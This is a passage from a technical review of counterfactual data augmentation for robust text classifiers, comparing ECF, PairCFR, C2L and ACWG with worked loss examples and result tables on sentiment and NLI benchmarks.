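| Unedited SNLI | 75.1 | 71.4 | 73.8 | 69.1 | 66.8 | 63.6 |
| Word swaps | 81.8 | 74.0 | 74.9 | 72.4 | 68.8 | 67.0 |
| Insertions | 71.1 | 79.0 | 71.7 | 68.2 | 57.8 | 68.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.2 | 76.6 | 75.4 | 70.8 | 67.3 | 70.4 |

As predicted, training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by 7.6 points and lowered it on four of the five other edit types, most of all on negation, although the negation test set has only 80 examples. Training on word swaps or phrase replacements beat the baseline on every type. In the table in the paper's main text, which comes from a single sample of the data, a model trained on word swaps instead fell 3 to 6 points below the baseline on all five other types. Joshi and He say that most of their trends hold across samples, but this one does not.

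The effect also fades when edits make up a small part of the data. When a tenth of 7,000 training examples were edits of one type, the model trained with insertions matched the baseline on negation and beat it by less than a point on each of the other five types. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, training with word swaps or phrase replacements beat the baseline on every edit type, and only training with negation edits lowered accuracy on other types, by 2 to 3 points. Joshi and He's data therefore show that models over-focus on the edited words for some kinds of edit, mainly in small training sets where half the examples are edits, but not that this happens in general.

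Their other experiments support the idea that variety matters. Accuracy on MNLI rose when they mixed in more types of edit while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. As they added more SNLI pairs, the advantage over unedited data disappeared at about 2,000 examples, which suggests that further edits mostly repeated types already present. The edits also helped less with RoBERTa, a stronger pretrained model than BERT. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with the edits and 59.7% with as many unedited examples, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with the edits and 73.8% with the unedited examples. It is unclear whether this trend continues in current models.

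### Shortcuts that the editors add

Over-focus could explain why the human edits gave RoBERTa no advantage on MNLI, and so could the less varied wording of the edited set. Neither readily explains why RoBERTa did worse on the Negation set after training with the edits than with the originals alone, as Huang and colleagues found. They guessed that the edits had strengthened an existing link between negation words and contradiction. Joshi and He checked this by counting labels among the examples with "no", "not" or "n't" in the hypothesis. Contradiction was already the most common label for these examples in the original data, and its share was larger in the edited data. RoBERTa's accuracy on the Negation set fell from 57.5% after training on unedited examples to 49.6% after training with the edits. On real MNLI examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, it fell from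 63.3% to 55.7%.

A worker who needs a contradiction can often get one by adding "not", and if many workers do so, the model learns to rely on that word. The same thing happened with word overlap. Among examples whose hypothesis takes more than 90% of its words from the premise, entailment was more common in the edited data than in the originals. A loss that gives more weight to the edited words would make both problems worse.

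### ECF: an invariance term and a pair term

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models*, call over-focus "myopia" and try to correct it with two additional loss terms. They call the method ECF, for "extracting complete causal features". A longer journal version, *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), adds a theory based on Fisher's linear discriminant, a classic method for separating two groups. Let $E$, $U$ and $R$ be the squared lengths of the ideal weights on the edited reasons, the unedited reasons and the shortcuts. A classifier trained on the originals uses all three groups, and one trained with the edits uses only the edited reasons. The second is closer in direction to a classifier that uses every real reason and no shortcut if

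$$\frac{U}{E} < \frac{R}{E + U}.$$

With Joshi and He's numbers, where $E + U$ and $R$ are both 1, this again means that the edits must cover more than half of the real evidence. Fan and colleagues suggest that a sentiment label has few reasons behind it, so the edits capture most of them, while a natural language inference label has many, which would explain why the edits help less on that task.

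The first extra term comes from invariant risk minimization (IRM), a training method published in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). IRM uses data from several sources, called environments, in which shortcuts relate to the label differently. It aims to learn an internal representation of the inputs for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. A representation that contains a shortcut doesn't meet this condition, because the best weight on the shortcut differs between environments.

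Checking the test exactly would require finding the best classifier for each environment at every training step. The practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the model's outputs by a number $w$ that is fixed at 1 and measures whether changing $w$ slightly would lower the loss in each environment. Fan and colleagues treat the originals and the edits as two environments, and their term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{IRM} = \sum_{e \in \{\text{orig},\,\text{edit}\}} \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, \mathcal{R}_e(w \cdot M) \right\|^2,$$

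where $M$ is the model and $\mathcal{R}_e$ its average loss in environment $e$. The term is zero if, in both environments, no small rescaling of the outputs would improve the predictions.

This seems unlikely to recover an unedited reason. In the worked example, the best weight on $b$ alone is 1 in the originals and −1 in the edits. A shortcut's best weight also changes between environments, so strict IRM would discard $b$ along with "horror". Defining the second environment as originals and edits together does not help, since the best weight on $b$ there is 0, which still differs from 1.

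Fan and colleagues argue that the originals contain information that the edited data lack, and they prove that a mixture of the two classifiers can be closer to the ideal classifier than either one alone. With $E = U = 0.5$ and $R = 1$, for instance, the cosine with the ideal is 0.71 for each classifier and 0.82 for the best mixture. But that mixture keeps a third of the original classifier's weight on the shortcuts, and an invariance penalty would remove that weight. The proof therefore supports combining edited data with more ordinary data more strongly than it supports IRM.

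IRMv1 has other known weaknesses. Its theoretical guarantee requires more environments than shortcuts, according to *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), and ECF has two environments. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) points out that the penalty also cannot distinguish between solutions that reach zero training loss. In a two-label task, a model that gives every training text a logit of 5 in favour of the correct label has a penalty of about 0.001 per environment. Fan and colleagues multiply the penalty by 0.1 for BERT and RoBERTa, so it could have very little influence once these models fit the few thousand training texts. According to *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025), methods built on this penalty often fail to beat a well-tuned model trained in the ordinary way.

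The second term is a pair loss. The last layer of a classifier has one vector per label, $h_Y$, and computes the logit for a label as the dot product of that vector with the text's representation $h$. Fan and colleagues split $h$ into a part parallel to the vector of its correct label and a part $h_{\perp Y}$ perpendicular to it, which has no effect on that label's logit. They take the perpendicular part as a stand-in for the shortcuts and penalize any difference in it between an original and its edit, marked with asterisks:

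$$\mathcal{L}_{OCD} = \left\| h_{\perp Y} - h^*_{\perp Y^*} \right\|^2$$

If the label vectors are opposite, this term is zero when the original and the edit differ only along the classifier's own direction. This is the gradient supervision condition applied at the last layer instead of the input, and it has the same effect on $b$. If the representation in the worked example is $(a, b)$, a classifier with weights $(1, 0)$ has a loss of 0 on the first pair, and one with weights $(0.5, 0.5)$ has a loss of 2. The pair term could help by making the model less sensitive to a worker's incidental changes, but it does not encourage the model to use the evidence that the worker left unchanged.

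The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_P + \alpha\mathcal{L}_{IRM} + \beta\mathcal{L}_{OCD}$, where $\mathcal{L}_P$ is the ordinary prediction loss. For BERT and RoBERTa, both weights are 0.1.

### Results of ECF

On the human-edited reviews, the journal version reports higher average accuracy on SST-2, Amazon and Yelp with ECF for every model. BERT rose from 88.4% to 90.1% and RoBERTa from 91.6% to 93.0%. On MNLI, BERT rose from 63.5% to 64.7% and RoBERTa from 71.0% to 72.7%. The results have no standard deviations. The conference paper gives BERT the same ECF score on sentiment, 90.1%, but a baseline of 89.0%, so the gain was 1.1 points there and 1.7 in the journal version.

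Fan and colleagues also found that RoBERTa more often labelled positive SST-2 sentences as negative after training with the edits, especially sentences with a complex structure. One review calls a film predictable but praises its style and depth. The model trained on the originals gave "positive" a probability of 0.99, the model trained with the edits gave "negative" 0.52, and the model trained with ECF gave "positive" 0.78. Over-focus should produce errors like this, because workers mostly change opinion words and leave structural words such as "but" alone. However, this review is one of five examples that the researchers selected.

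Fan and colleagues ran their ablation, which removes one loss term at a time, only on sentiment. Removing either the IRM term or the pair term lowered accuracy in most cases, and they conclude that both contribute. They did not test the pair term with random partners, so the ablation does not show whether the pair term helps because of the pairing.

Qiu and colleagues re-ran ECF on the four pretrained models they had used to test gradient supervision. The averages below cover the same out-of-distribution test sets as before, four for sentiment and five for NLI.

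| Model | Sentiment, plain augmentation | Sentiment, ECF | Change | NLI, plain augmentation | NLI, ECF | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.34 | 86.25 | −0.09 | 52.69 | 54.76 | +2.07 |
| RoBERTa | 87.65 | 89.00 | +1.35 | 63.82 | 64.74 | +0.92 |
| SBERT | 85.14 | 85.46 | +0.32 | 51.57 | 47.58 | −3.99 |
| T5 | 88.12 | 89.54 | +1.42 | 63.74 | 63.20 | −0.54 |

ECF did better in five of the eight comparisons. RoBERTa's and T5's gains on sentiment were about as large as the gain Fan and colleagues reported for RoBERTa, but BERT's gain on sentiment disappeared. ECF's scores also varied less from run to run on most of the sentiment sets.

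On NLI, most of the improvement comes from the Negation set, where BERT gained 7.0 points and RoBERTa 5.9. Neither model gained more than 0.5 on either half of MNLI, whereas Fan and colleagues found gains of 1.2 and 1.7. ECF may therefore weaken the link between negation and contradiction that the edits had strengthened, while helping little on ordinary sentence pairs. RoBERTa's NLI average of 64.74% is almost the same as the 64.65% it reached with an equal number of unedited examples.

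SBERT's NLI average fell from 51.57% to 47.58%, below the 50.90% it reached without any edits. Its accuracy dropped by 5 to 7 points on every test set except Negation, and by 7 points on SNLI. This looks more like a training failure than a trade of accuracy on familiar data for robustness, which would have lowered accuracy only on SNLI. The extra loss terms may have been too strong for this model. Fan and colleagues found that results changed little with the weights of the two terms, but they did not test SBERT.

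## PairCFR: a contrastive loss with the edited text as a negative example

Qiu and colleagues re-ran gradient supervision and ECF as baselines for their method, PairCFR. PairCFR had higher average out-of-distribution accuracy in all eight comparisons (four models on two tasks). It works on the vectors that a model's encoder computes for whole texts. It trains the encoder to place a text closer to other texts with the same label than to its own edited version, even though the edited version shares most of its words.

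### Contrastive learning with labels

The loss comes from image classification, where Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues used it to train encoders in *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020). Each image in a batch serves in turn as the anchor. The other images with its label are its positives, and the images with different labels are its negatives. The loss is small when the anchor's vector is similar to those of its positives and dissimilar to those of its negatives. Earlier contrastive methods used no labels and counted only an altered copy of the same image as a positive, so they pushed apart the vectors for photographs of two different dogs. Khosla and colleagues trained an encoder with the labelled version, then froze it and fitted a linear classifier on top. The classifier reached 81.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, which was 0.8 percentage points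 above the best published result for the same architecture.

Gunel, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning*, added the contrastive loss to cross-entropy. With 20 labelled examples, this raised the accuracy of RoBERTa-Large from 39.3% to 42.7% on MNLI and from 65.0% to 75.7% on QNLI, a related task built from questions and answers. With 1,000 examples, the gains shrank to 0.1 and 0.6 points. These experiments used no counterfactual pairs, so a contrastive loss can help without them, at least when labelled data are scarce. A fair test of PairCFR therefore needs a baseline that has the contrastive loss but no edited texts.

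### How PairCFR builds its batches and its loss

PairCFR starts by batching each original text with its edits. A sentiment batch of 16 reviews has eight originals and their eight edits, and an NLI batch of 30 has six originals with four edits each.

The encoder turns every text into a vector, and the similarity $s_{ij}$ of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. For an anchor $x_i$ with positives $P_i$ and negatives $N_i$, the contrastive loss is

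$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = -\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p \in P_i} \log \frac{e^{s_{ip}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ip}/\tau} + \sum_{n \in N_i} e^{s_{in}/\tau}}.$$

The positives are texts in the batch with the anchor's label, and the negatives are all those with a different label, including the anchor's own edit. The temperature $\tau$ divides every similarity, so a low temperature magnifies the differences between similarities and makes the loss depend mostly on the negatives closest to the anchor.

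Suppose the anchor is an unfavourable review of a horror film. Its positives might be unfavourable reviews of a comedy and a documentary, and its negatives include the same horror review edited to be favourable. An encoder that represents reviews mainly by genre would place the anchor close to its edit and far from its positives, so the loss would be large. To lower the loss, the encoder has to represent something that the anchor shares with the other unfavourable reviews but not with its edit.

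In NLI, some positives also come from the same original. For example, when the original was an entailment, one worker edited the premise to make it a contradiction, and another edited the hypothesis. The loss draws these two edits together because they have the same label, and pushes both away from the original.

The full loss is a weighted average, $\lambda\mathcal{L}_{CL} + (1 - \lambda)\mathcal{L}_{CE}$. The contrastive term trains only the encoder, while cross-entropy also trains the classification layer on top.

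PairCFR's denominator leaves out the anchor's other positives, which Khosla and colleagues included. Their loss can therefore push away a positive that is already much closer to the anchor than the rest. PairCFR compares each positive only with negatives, so its loss always pulls positives closer.

### One anchor at two temperatures

Suppose an anchor has a similarity of 0.6 to its positive, 0.9 to its edited version, and 0.2 to each of two ordinary negatives. The loss is the negative logarithm of the positive's share of the denominator.

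| Partner | Similarity | $e^{s/\tau}$ at $\tau = 0.3$ | Share at 0.3 | Share at 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.6 | 7.39 | 23.6% | 1.4% |
| Edit of the anchor | 0.9 | 20.09 | 64.0% | 98.6% |
| Ordinary negative (each of two) | 0.2 | 1.95 | 6.2% | 0.004% |

At a temperature of 0.3, the loss is $-\log 0.236 = 1.45$. At 0.07, which Qiu and colleagues used for RoBERTa and T5 on sentiment, it is 4.30.

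A negative's share determines its influence on training, because the derivative of the loss with respect to $s_{in}$ is that share divided by $\tau$. At a temperature of 0.3, the edit has about ten times the influence of an ordinary negative, and at 0.07 about 22,000 times. The gradient formula given by Qiu and colleagues contains the share as a factor, although they write that all negatives "equally contribute" to updating the weights. Khosla and colleagues derived the same pattern for their loss and count it as an advantage, because training concentrates on hard cases without a separate search for them. Gunel and colleagues note that a lower temperature increases the influence of examples that are harder to separate.

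The push on the anchor's vector depends on how fast the cosine changes as the vector turns, as well as on the weight on the similarity. This rate is $\sqrt{1 - s^2}$, which is small when the two vectors are nearly parallel. It is 0.44 for the edit and 0.98 for an ordinary negative. With this factor included, the edit pushes the anchor's vector 4.6 times as hard as an ordinary negative at a temperature of 0.3, about 9,800 times as hard at 0.07, and only 1.2 times as hard at 0.7, a typical setting for NLI. The claim of equal contributions is therefore roughly right for the NLI runs and badly wrong for some of the sentiment runs.

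The next table lists the settings that Qiu and colleagues chose on validation data. It also gives the weight of the edited text relative to one ordinary negative, assuming the similarities in the example.

| Model | Sentiment $\lambda$ | Sentiment $\tau$ | Weight of the edit | NLI $\lambda$ | NLI $\tau$ | Weight of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.7 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
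| RoBERTa | 0.9 | 0.07 | 22,000 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| SBERT | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| T5 | 0.8 | 0.07 | 22,000 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.7 |

The search the paper describes covers values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so 0.07 must have come from somewhere else. Qiu and colleagues suggest that sentiment models depend too heavily on the edited words and so need more regularization from the contrastive term, meaning a higher $\lambda$ and a lower temperature. But a lower temperature concentrates the term on the edited text, which a model can separate from the original only through the words the worker changed. It seems more likely that the edited words carry most of the evidence in a sentiment review, as Fan and colleagues suggested, and that concentrating on them does little harm.

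### The claim that the loss widens the set of features

PairCFR is meant to correct over-focus on the edited words. Qiu and colleagues say they prove that the contrastive loss makes a model use a broader range of features. Their argument assumes a linear encoder, $z = W^\top x$, and computes the part of the gradient that comes from one negative:

$$\left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{CL}}{\partial W}\right|_{s_{in}} = \frac{1}{\tau} P_{in}\left(x_i x_n^\top + x_n x_i^\top\right)W,$$

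where $P_{in}$ is the negative's share. The matrix in brackets contains a product for every pair of features, edited or not, so they conclude that training takes the whole feature set into account. They add that the anchor's edit differs from it only in the edited features, while other negatives differ in the rest too, so the model must use both kinds of feature to tell them all apart.

A gradient with an entry for every feature does not mean that every feature gains weight. The cross-entropy gradient for a linear classifier, $(p - y)x$, also has an entry for every feature, yet plain augmentation still removes the weight from unedited features. The argument also leaves out the positive examples, which matter too.

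The four reviews in the earlier worked example can test the claim. The verdict $a$ always matches the label, and the opinion of the acting $b$ is perfectly balanced across labels because no worker edited it. Let the encoder multiply $a$ by $w_a$ and $b$ by $w_b$, and write $u = w_a^2$ and $v = w_b^2$. Take the favourable review $(1, 1)$ as the anchor. Using dot products as similarities, as the derivation does, gives these values:

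- $u - v$ for the positive $(1, -1)$
- $v - u$ for the anchor's edit $(-1, 1)$
- $-u - v$ for the other negative $(-1, -1)$

The loss is then

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-2(u - v)/\tau} + e^{-2u/\tau}\right),$$

which rises with $v$, so training shrinks the weight on the acting. The other negative does push $v$ up, as Qiu and colleagues argue, with a strength equal to its share. The positive pushes $v$ down with a strength equal to the combined share of the two negatives, because it differs from the anchor only in the acting. That more than offsets the other negative's push, and the edit pushes $v$ down too.

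The minimum is the same with cosine similarity. At a temperature of 0.3, the loss is 0.71 when the two weights are equal and 0.003 when the weight on the acting is zero. A weight of zero is best at any temperature. By symmetry, the other three reviews give the same loss as anchors.

Any feature that workers leave unedited is balanced in this way, so the contrastive loss does not help the model learn a reason that no worker edited. Varied edits remain the main remedy.

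Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, reach a similar result in a more general setting. In their example the labels are "dog" and "cat", and half of the animals in each group are fluffy, so fluffiness is balanced across labels. They study a linear encoder with a slightly different supervised contrastive loss. Some of the many solutions that minimize this loss keep fluffiness, but the one with the smallest weights removes it completely. In a simulation, gradient descent learned the balanced feature early and later unlearned it. The four groups of test examples were well separated by epoch 45, and then the two groups within each label merged. This merging is called class collapse, and *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives training settings that avoid it.

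A pretrained encoder fine-tuned for a few epochs may never reach that minimum. Qiu and colleagues train for at most 20 epochs and keep the model with the lowest validation loss, which could preserve features that longer training would remove. Xue and colleagues also prove that adding an unsupervised contrastive term, whose positives are altered copies of the same example, lets the smallest-weight solution keep balanced features, but PairCFR has no such term.

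### Design and main results

Qiu and colleagues tested PairCFR on the same four models and human-edited data as the baselines, again with ten training runs for sentiment and seven for NLI, each from a different random seed. They tuned the learning rate, batch size, $\lambda$ and $\tau$ on validation data for each model and task.

Besides plain augmentation, they included three baselines without counterfactual edits, each with as many training examples as the edited set:

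- training on originals only, with cross-entropy
- a contrastive loss that uses back-translations as extra positives, which are paraphrases made by translating a text into another language and back
- a contrastive loss that searches the original training set for counterexamples, favouring texts that the model classifies with low confidence

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the same out-of-distribution test sets as before.

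| Task and model | Originals only | Contrastive, back-translations | Contrastive, counterexamples | Plain augmentation | PairCFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | 85.42 | 85.75 | 86.43 | 86.34 | 87.66 |
| Sentiment, RoBERTa | 87.14 | 89.27 | 89.50 | 87.65 | 89.87 |
| Sentiment, SBERT | 84.09 | 84.88 | 85.49 | 85.14 | 85.93 |
| Sentiment, T5 | 88.06 | 88.48 | unreliable | 88.12 | 89.79 |
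| NLI, BERT | 52.41 | 52.44 | 47.35 | 52.69 | 55.59 |
| NLI, RoBERTa | 64.65 | 65.93 | 65.37 | 63.82 | 66.78 |
| NLI, SBERT | 50.90 | 51.64 | 51.19 | 51.57 | 53.27 |
| NLI, T5 | 55.17 | 56.56 | 62.50 | 63.74 | 64.98 |

PairCFR has the highest average in every row. It beats plain augmentation by 1.5 points on average for sentiment and 2.2 for NLI. Its results also vary less between seeds. For BERT on tweets, for example, the standard deviation is 0.4 points, compared with 2.7 for plain augmentation.

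A few cells in the published tables conflict. In the T5 row for sentiment, three of the counterexample baseline's five scores are identical to PairCFR's scores with RoBERTa, including the standard deviations, so they look like a copying error. T5's accuracy on tweets with PairCFR is 87.90% in one table and 87.03% in another, and using the lower figure would reduce T5's average to 89.58%. These discrepancies don't change the overall picture, but they make differences of a few tenths of a point hard to trust.

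With RoBERTa, the contrastive loss on unedited texts and their back-translations is a stronger competitor to PairCFR than plain augmentation. On sentiment, it gained 2.1 of the 2.7 points that PairCFR gained over training on originals only, and on NLI it gained 1.3 of 2.1. Most of PairCFR's advantage with RoBERTa therefore doesn't depend on counterfactual edits. With the other three models, the same baseline gained less than half of what PairCFR did, so the edits seem to matter more there. They seem to matter most for T5 on NLI, where plain augmentation alone raised the average by 8.6 points and PairCFR added another 1.2.

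Qiu and colleagues also ran t-tests across seeds. Of the 36 out-of-distribution comparisons between PairCFR and plain augmentation, 25 have a p-value below 0.05, far more than chance would produce. The tests measure only the variation between seeds, not how the results might change with another sample of originals or other workers' edits.

PairCFR did worse than some methods without edits on two test sets. On Yelp, the contrastive loss with back-translations beat it for all four models, by up to 2 points. On the Negation set, the same baseline beat it for every model except T5, and SBERT's accuracy was 37.3% with PairCFR, compared with 45.2% after training on originals only. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this happened because the two sets resemble the training data. That is plausible for Yelp, where training on originals only already works well, but less so for Negation, whose hypotheses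 all end in an odd added phrase. A more likely cause there is the link between negation words and contradiction that Joshi and He found in the human edits, which a loss that separates originals from their edits would not remove.

On data like the training set, PairCFR was slightly less accurate than training on originals only, by 2.4 to 5.5 points on SNLI and 0.3 to 0.9 points on IMDb.

### Batch size

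Qiu and colleagues varied the batch size from 2 to 64 for BERT on sentiment and from 5 to 60 for T5 on NLI. As the batch size grew, accuracy rose at first and then levelled off or fell slightly. They argue that additional ordinary negatives force the model to use more features, but too many dilute the information in the edits.

The dilution depends on the temperature. With the similarities in the worked example and a temperature of 0.3, the edit has 60% of the total weight on negatives in a batch of 16 reviews, where there are seven ordinary negatives. In a batch of 64, where there are 31, it has 25%. At a temperature of 0.07, it would still have over 99% in a batch of 64, so dilution should barely affect RoBERTa and T5 on sentiment.

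The poor results at small batch sizes have simpler possible causes. A batch of two reviews holds one original and its edit, so neither has a positive and the contrastive term is undefined. Batch size also changes how often the model updates, from about 1,700 times per epoch at size 2 to about 53 at size 64, which affects training with cross-entropy too. The batch-size experiment has no runs with cross-entropy alone, but Gunel and colleagues did make that comparison. When they raised the batch size from 16 to 256 with RoBERTa-Base on four tasks, accuracy rose by an average of 0.70 points with the contrastive term and 0.73 without it. The benefit of larger batches in those runs therefore had little to do with the number of negatives.

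The few-shot experiments are also evidence against the explanation based on ordinary negatives. BERT trained with PairCFR on 100 examples from the human-edited SNLI data beat the other methods by around 6 points on the Spelling Error set. The batch size was 5, which is one original with its four edits. If each batch held exactly one such group, the model never compared a text with a negative from another original, so the gain can't have come from those comparisons.

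### Edits per text and neutral examples

To test whether more varied edits help, Qiu and colleagues trained T5 with one, two, three or four edits for each SNLI original. Average out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 58.6% with one edit to 60.8%, 62.1% and 64.5% with two, three and four. But the training set also grew from about 3,300 examples to 8,300, so the gain could come from either the extra data or the variety. Keeping the number of examples fixed, by using fewer originals as the edits per original increase, would separate the two effects.

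They also compared the four-edit model with T5 trained on 20,000 unedited examples, which reached 61.2% with the same pair of losses. They describe this set as three times larger, but it is about 2.4 times larger than the 8,300 examples used with edits. Nearly all of the difference in accuracy comes from the Word Overlap set, where the model trained with edits scored 67.1% and the other 52.9%. Their averages over the other four test sets were 63.9% and 63.3%. The edits were still an efficient use of data, since 8,300 examples did slightly better than 20,000, but the improvement in robustness is small outside the Word Overlap set.

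Leaving neutral examples out of the contrastive term affected BERT more than most of the differences between methods did. Qiu and colleagues tested this in NLI, keeping the number of training examples the same. BERT's average out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 53.9% to 55.6%, with gains of about 3 points on Negation and Word Overlap, and its accuracy on SNLI rose by 2.1 points. They explain that neutral pairs have no common pattern. A hypothesis may be neutral because it concerns something else entirely or because it adds one detail that the premise doesn't settle, so a loss that draws such pairs together trains the encoder on a similarity that may not exist. *SALAD* (2025), a later contrastive method, also leaves the neutral class out of its NLI edits.

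The BERT score for NLI in the main comparison excludes neutral examples. With them included, PairCFR's 53.9% would be below both gradient supervision (54.2%) and ECF (54.8%). The paper does not list this choice among the settings tuned on validation data, though validation data would probably have favoured it, since leaving out neutral examples also raised accuracy on SNLI. Even so, at least for BERT, PairCFR's lead over earlier pair losses on this task depends on which labels it contrasts.

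### Larger models

Every result for PairCFR comes from models of at most 250 million parameters, and no replication on a larger model seems to have appeared since 2024. Qiu and colleagues name their use of older, moderately sized models as a limitation and propose testing larger ones with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small fraction of a model's weights. They also want to train on a larger set of edits written by language models, though they expect these to be noisier than human edits.

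PairCFR needs one vector per text, which BERT provides at a marker at the start of the input. Current language models that generate text have no such designated vector, so a developer applying PairCFR to them would have to choose one, such as the internal state at the last word. Fitting many pairs into a batch also takes more memory with a large model.

More recent work on counterfactual edits has mostly tested other training methods. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, plain augmentation with machine-written counterfactuals lowered robustness on English NLI, but training on edits in several languages raised robustness for Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. A contrastive term might have reversed the drop in English robustness, as it did for RoBERTa with the human edits.

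## Triplet losses: C2L with masked words and SALAD with language-model edits

A triplet loss trains an encoder to place an anchor text closer to a positive text than to a negative one. In work on shortcuts, the anchor is an original training text, the positive is a copy with changes that shouldn't affect the label, and the negative is a copy with changes to the words that decide it. The triplet loss compares each text only with its own two copies, whereas the contrastive loss of Qiu and colleagues uses a batch of other texts.

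### The loss, with one triplet worked through

Let $d$ be the distance between the encoder's vectors for two texts. For an anchor $x$, a positive $x^+$ and a negative $x^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\left(0,\; d(x, x^+) - d(x, x^-) + \alpha\right).$$

The margin $\alpha$ sets how much farther the negative has to be from the anchor than the positive is. Once it is that much farther, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer affects training.

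Suppose again that an encoder reduces each review to two numbers, one for how favourable the wording is and one for the amount of horror. The anchor is an unfavourable review of a horror film at $(-1, 1)$. The positive is the same review with a few minor words blanked out, which the encoder places at $(-1, 0.7)$, a distance of 0.3 from the anchor. The negative is a favourable rewrite, which the encoder places at $(-0.5, 1)$, a distance of 0.5 from the anchor. With a margin of 1, the loss is $0.3 - 0.5 + 1 = 0.8$. The loss would be zero if the encoder placed the positive exactly on the anchor and the negative at $(0, 1)$.

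The horror score is the same in the anchor and the negative, so it adds nothing to the distance between them. If masking had left it unchanged in the positive too, the encoder could give horror any weight without changing the loss. A triplet loss therefore removes a shortcut directly only if the positive changes it. It also doesn't discourage the encoder from using a real reason for the label that stays the same in all three texts, whereas the PairCFR loss did in the earlier example.

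### C2L: masking one word that decides the label

*C2L* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) builds triplets without an editor or new labels. The negative is the original text with one causal word masked, such as "the movie was boring" with "boring" masked. A causal word is one that helps determine the label when everything else stays equal. Without it, the correct label can't be determined, so the negative is not a label-flipping edit and is left out of the cross-entropy loss. The positive is the original with a non-causal word masked, such as "the" or "movie".

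To find the causal word, they first train an ordinary classifier. They then proceed in three steps:

1. They compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to each word's input vector and add up its size over the training texts. Words with a high total are candidates.
2. For the top candidate in a text, a BERT model that they have not trained on the task proposes four substitutes. Its input at that position is half the original word and half a mask, so that the substitutes suit both the word's meaning and the sentence.
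3. The classifier labels the four resulting texts. If two come out positive and two negative, the word counts as causal and the search stops. Otherwise they try the next candidate.

Using four substitutes makes one wrong prediction less damaging. Choi and colleagues found that classifier errors harmed the check when they used fewer. In a film review saying that celebrity cameos don't automatically equal laughs, the gradient ranking alone picks "celebrity", while the full procedure picks "not". The extra work added about five hours to training on SST-2.

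The procedure reduces the influence of the classifier's shortcuts but does not remove it, because the biased classifier still labels the substitutes that BERT proposes. If it treats "horror" as negative and "romantic" as positive, the four substitutes for a genre word could easily split two and two, and the genre would count as causal. The rule can also reject a word that is causal. If BERT replaces "boring" with four words of praise, all four labels flip and the split is uneven. Even if each substitute had an independent 50% chance of either label, an exact two-two split would occur only three times in eight.

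Stopping at the first causal word can also leave other causal words unmarked. If a review calls the plot dull and the acting wooden, only "dull" may be marked as causal, and the positive example may then mask "wooden". The loss would train the encoder to ignore a real reason for the label, which is the over-focus that Joshi and He described for human edits.

The table below compares C2L with variants that Choi and colleagues trained with the same loss. The figures are BERT's accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The first two columns are for models trained only on the original reviews or sentence pairs and tested on the human edits. The last column is the mean of six transfers, in which a model is trained on one of IMDb, SST-2 and FineFood (food reviews) and tested on another.

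| Training | Edited IMDb | Edited SNLI | Six transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 89.3 | 52.7 | 83.6 |
| Triplet loss, other texts as partners | 90.4 | 52.2 | 83.8 |
| Triplet loss, masks top gradient word | 91.9 | 53.2 | 83.5 |
| Triplet loss, one substitute | 90.9 | 53.0 | 84.3 |
| C2L, four substitutes | 92.6 | 54.5 | 85.5 |

In the second row, the positive is another text with the anchor's label and the negative is a text with a different label. This is close to the control missing from the gradient supervision experiments, which would have used random partners with the correct labels. The loss added 0.2 points on the six transfers with these partners and 1.9 with the masked copies. That is good evidence that the gain came from relating each text to its own copies rather than from having an extra loss term. The 1.8-point gain on edited SNLI is weaker evidence because the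 standard deviations are about 2.

### Texts with several causal words

Song, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search*, object that changing one word often isn't enough. If a reviewer calls a film interesting and important, changing only "interesting" to "boring" makes the review contradict itself. Their method, ACWG, keeps the fifth of the vocabulary that most influences a trained classifier, then searches for groups of up to three words that change the classifier's output most when replaced with antonyms. It masks any word that has no antonym.

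ACWG makes a negative from each of the three most influential word groups in a text. Its loss uses a learned weighted average of the negatives' distances from the anchor. Training can lower this loss by shifting weight to the negative that is already farthest away, so the learned weights may favour the easiest negative. In an ablation, using only the most influential group lowered accuracy, but replacing the word groups with single keywords lowered it more.

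Song and colleagues trained BERT separately on each of 12 datasets of reviews or toxic language and tested it on four related datasets, including the training dataset. Mean accuracy was 80.6% with cross-entropy, 82.3% with C2L and 83.9% with ACWG. With RoBERTa, C2L raised average accuracy for all 12 training datasets, by a mean of 3.0 points. The tables don't include standard deviations.

*SALAD* re-ran C2L with less favourable results. After training on the 1,707 original reviews, RoBERTa-large averaged 84.1% on four outside sentiment datasets with C2L and 85.6% with cross-entropy alone. When the same model trained on the much larger SST-2, IMDb and FineFood sets, it averaged 89.7% with C2L and 89.6% with cross-entropy across the six transfers. Both groups compared C2L with their own methods, so neither had much reason to tune it carefully. C2L's gains do not seem to carry over reliably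 to other models.

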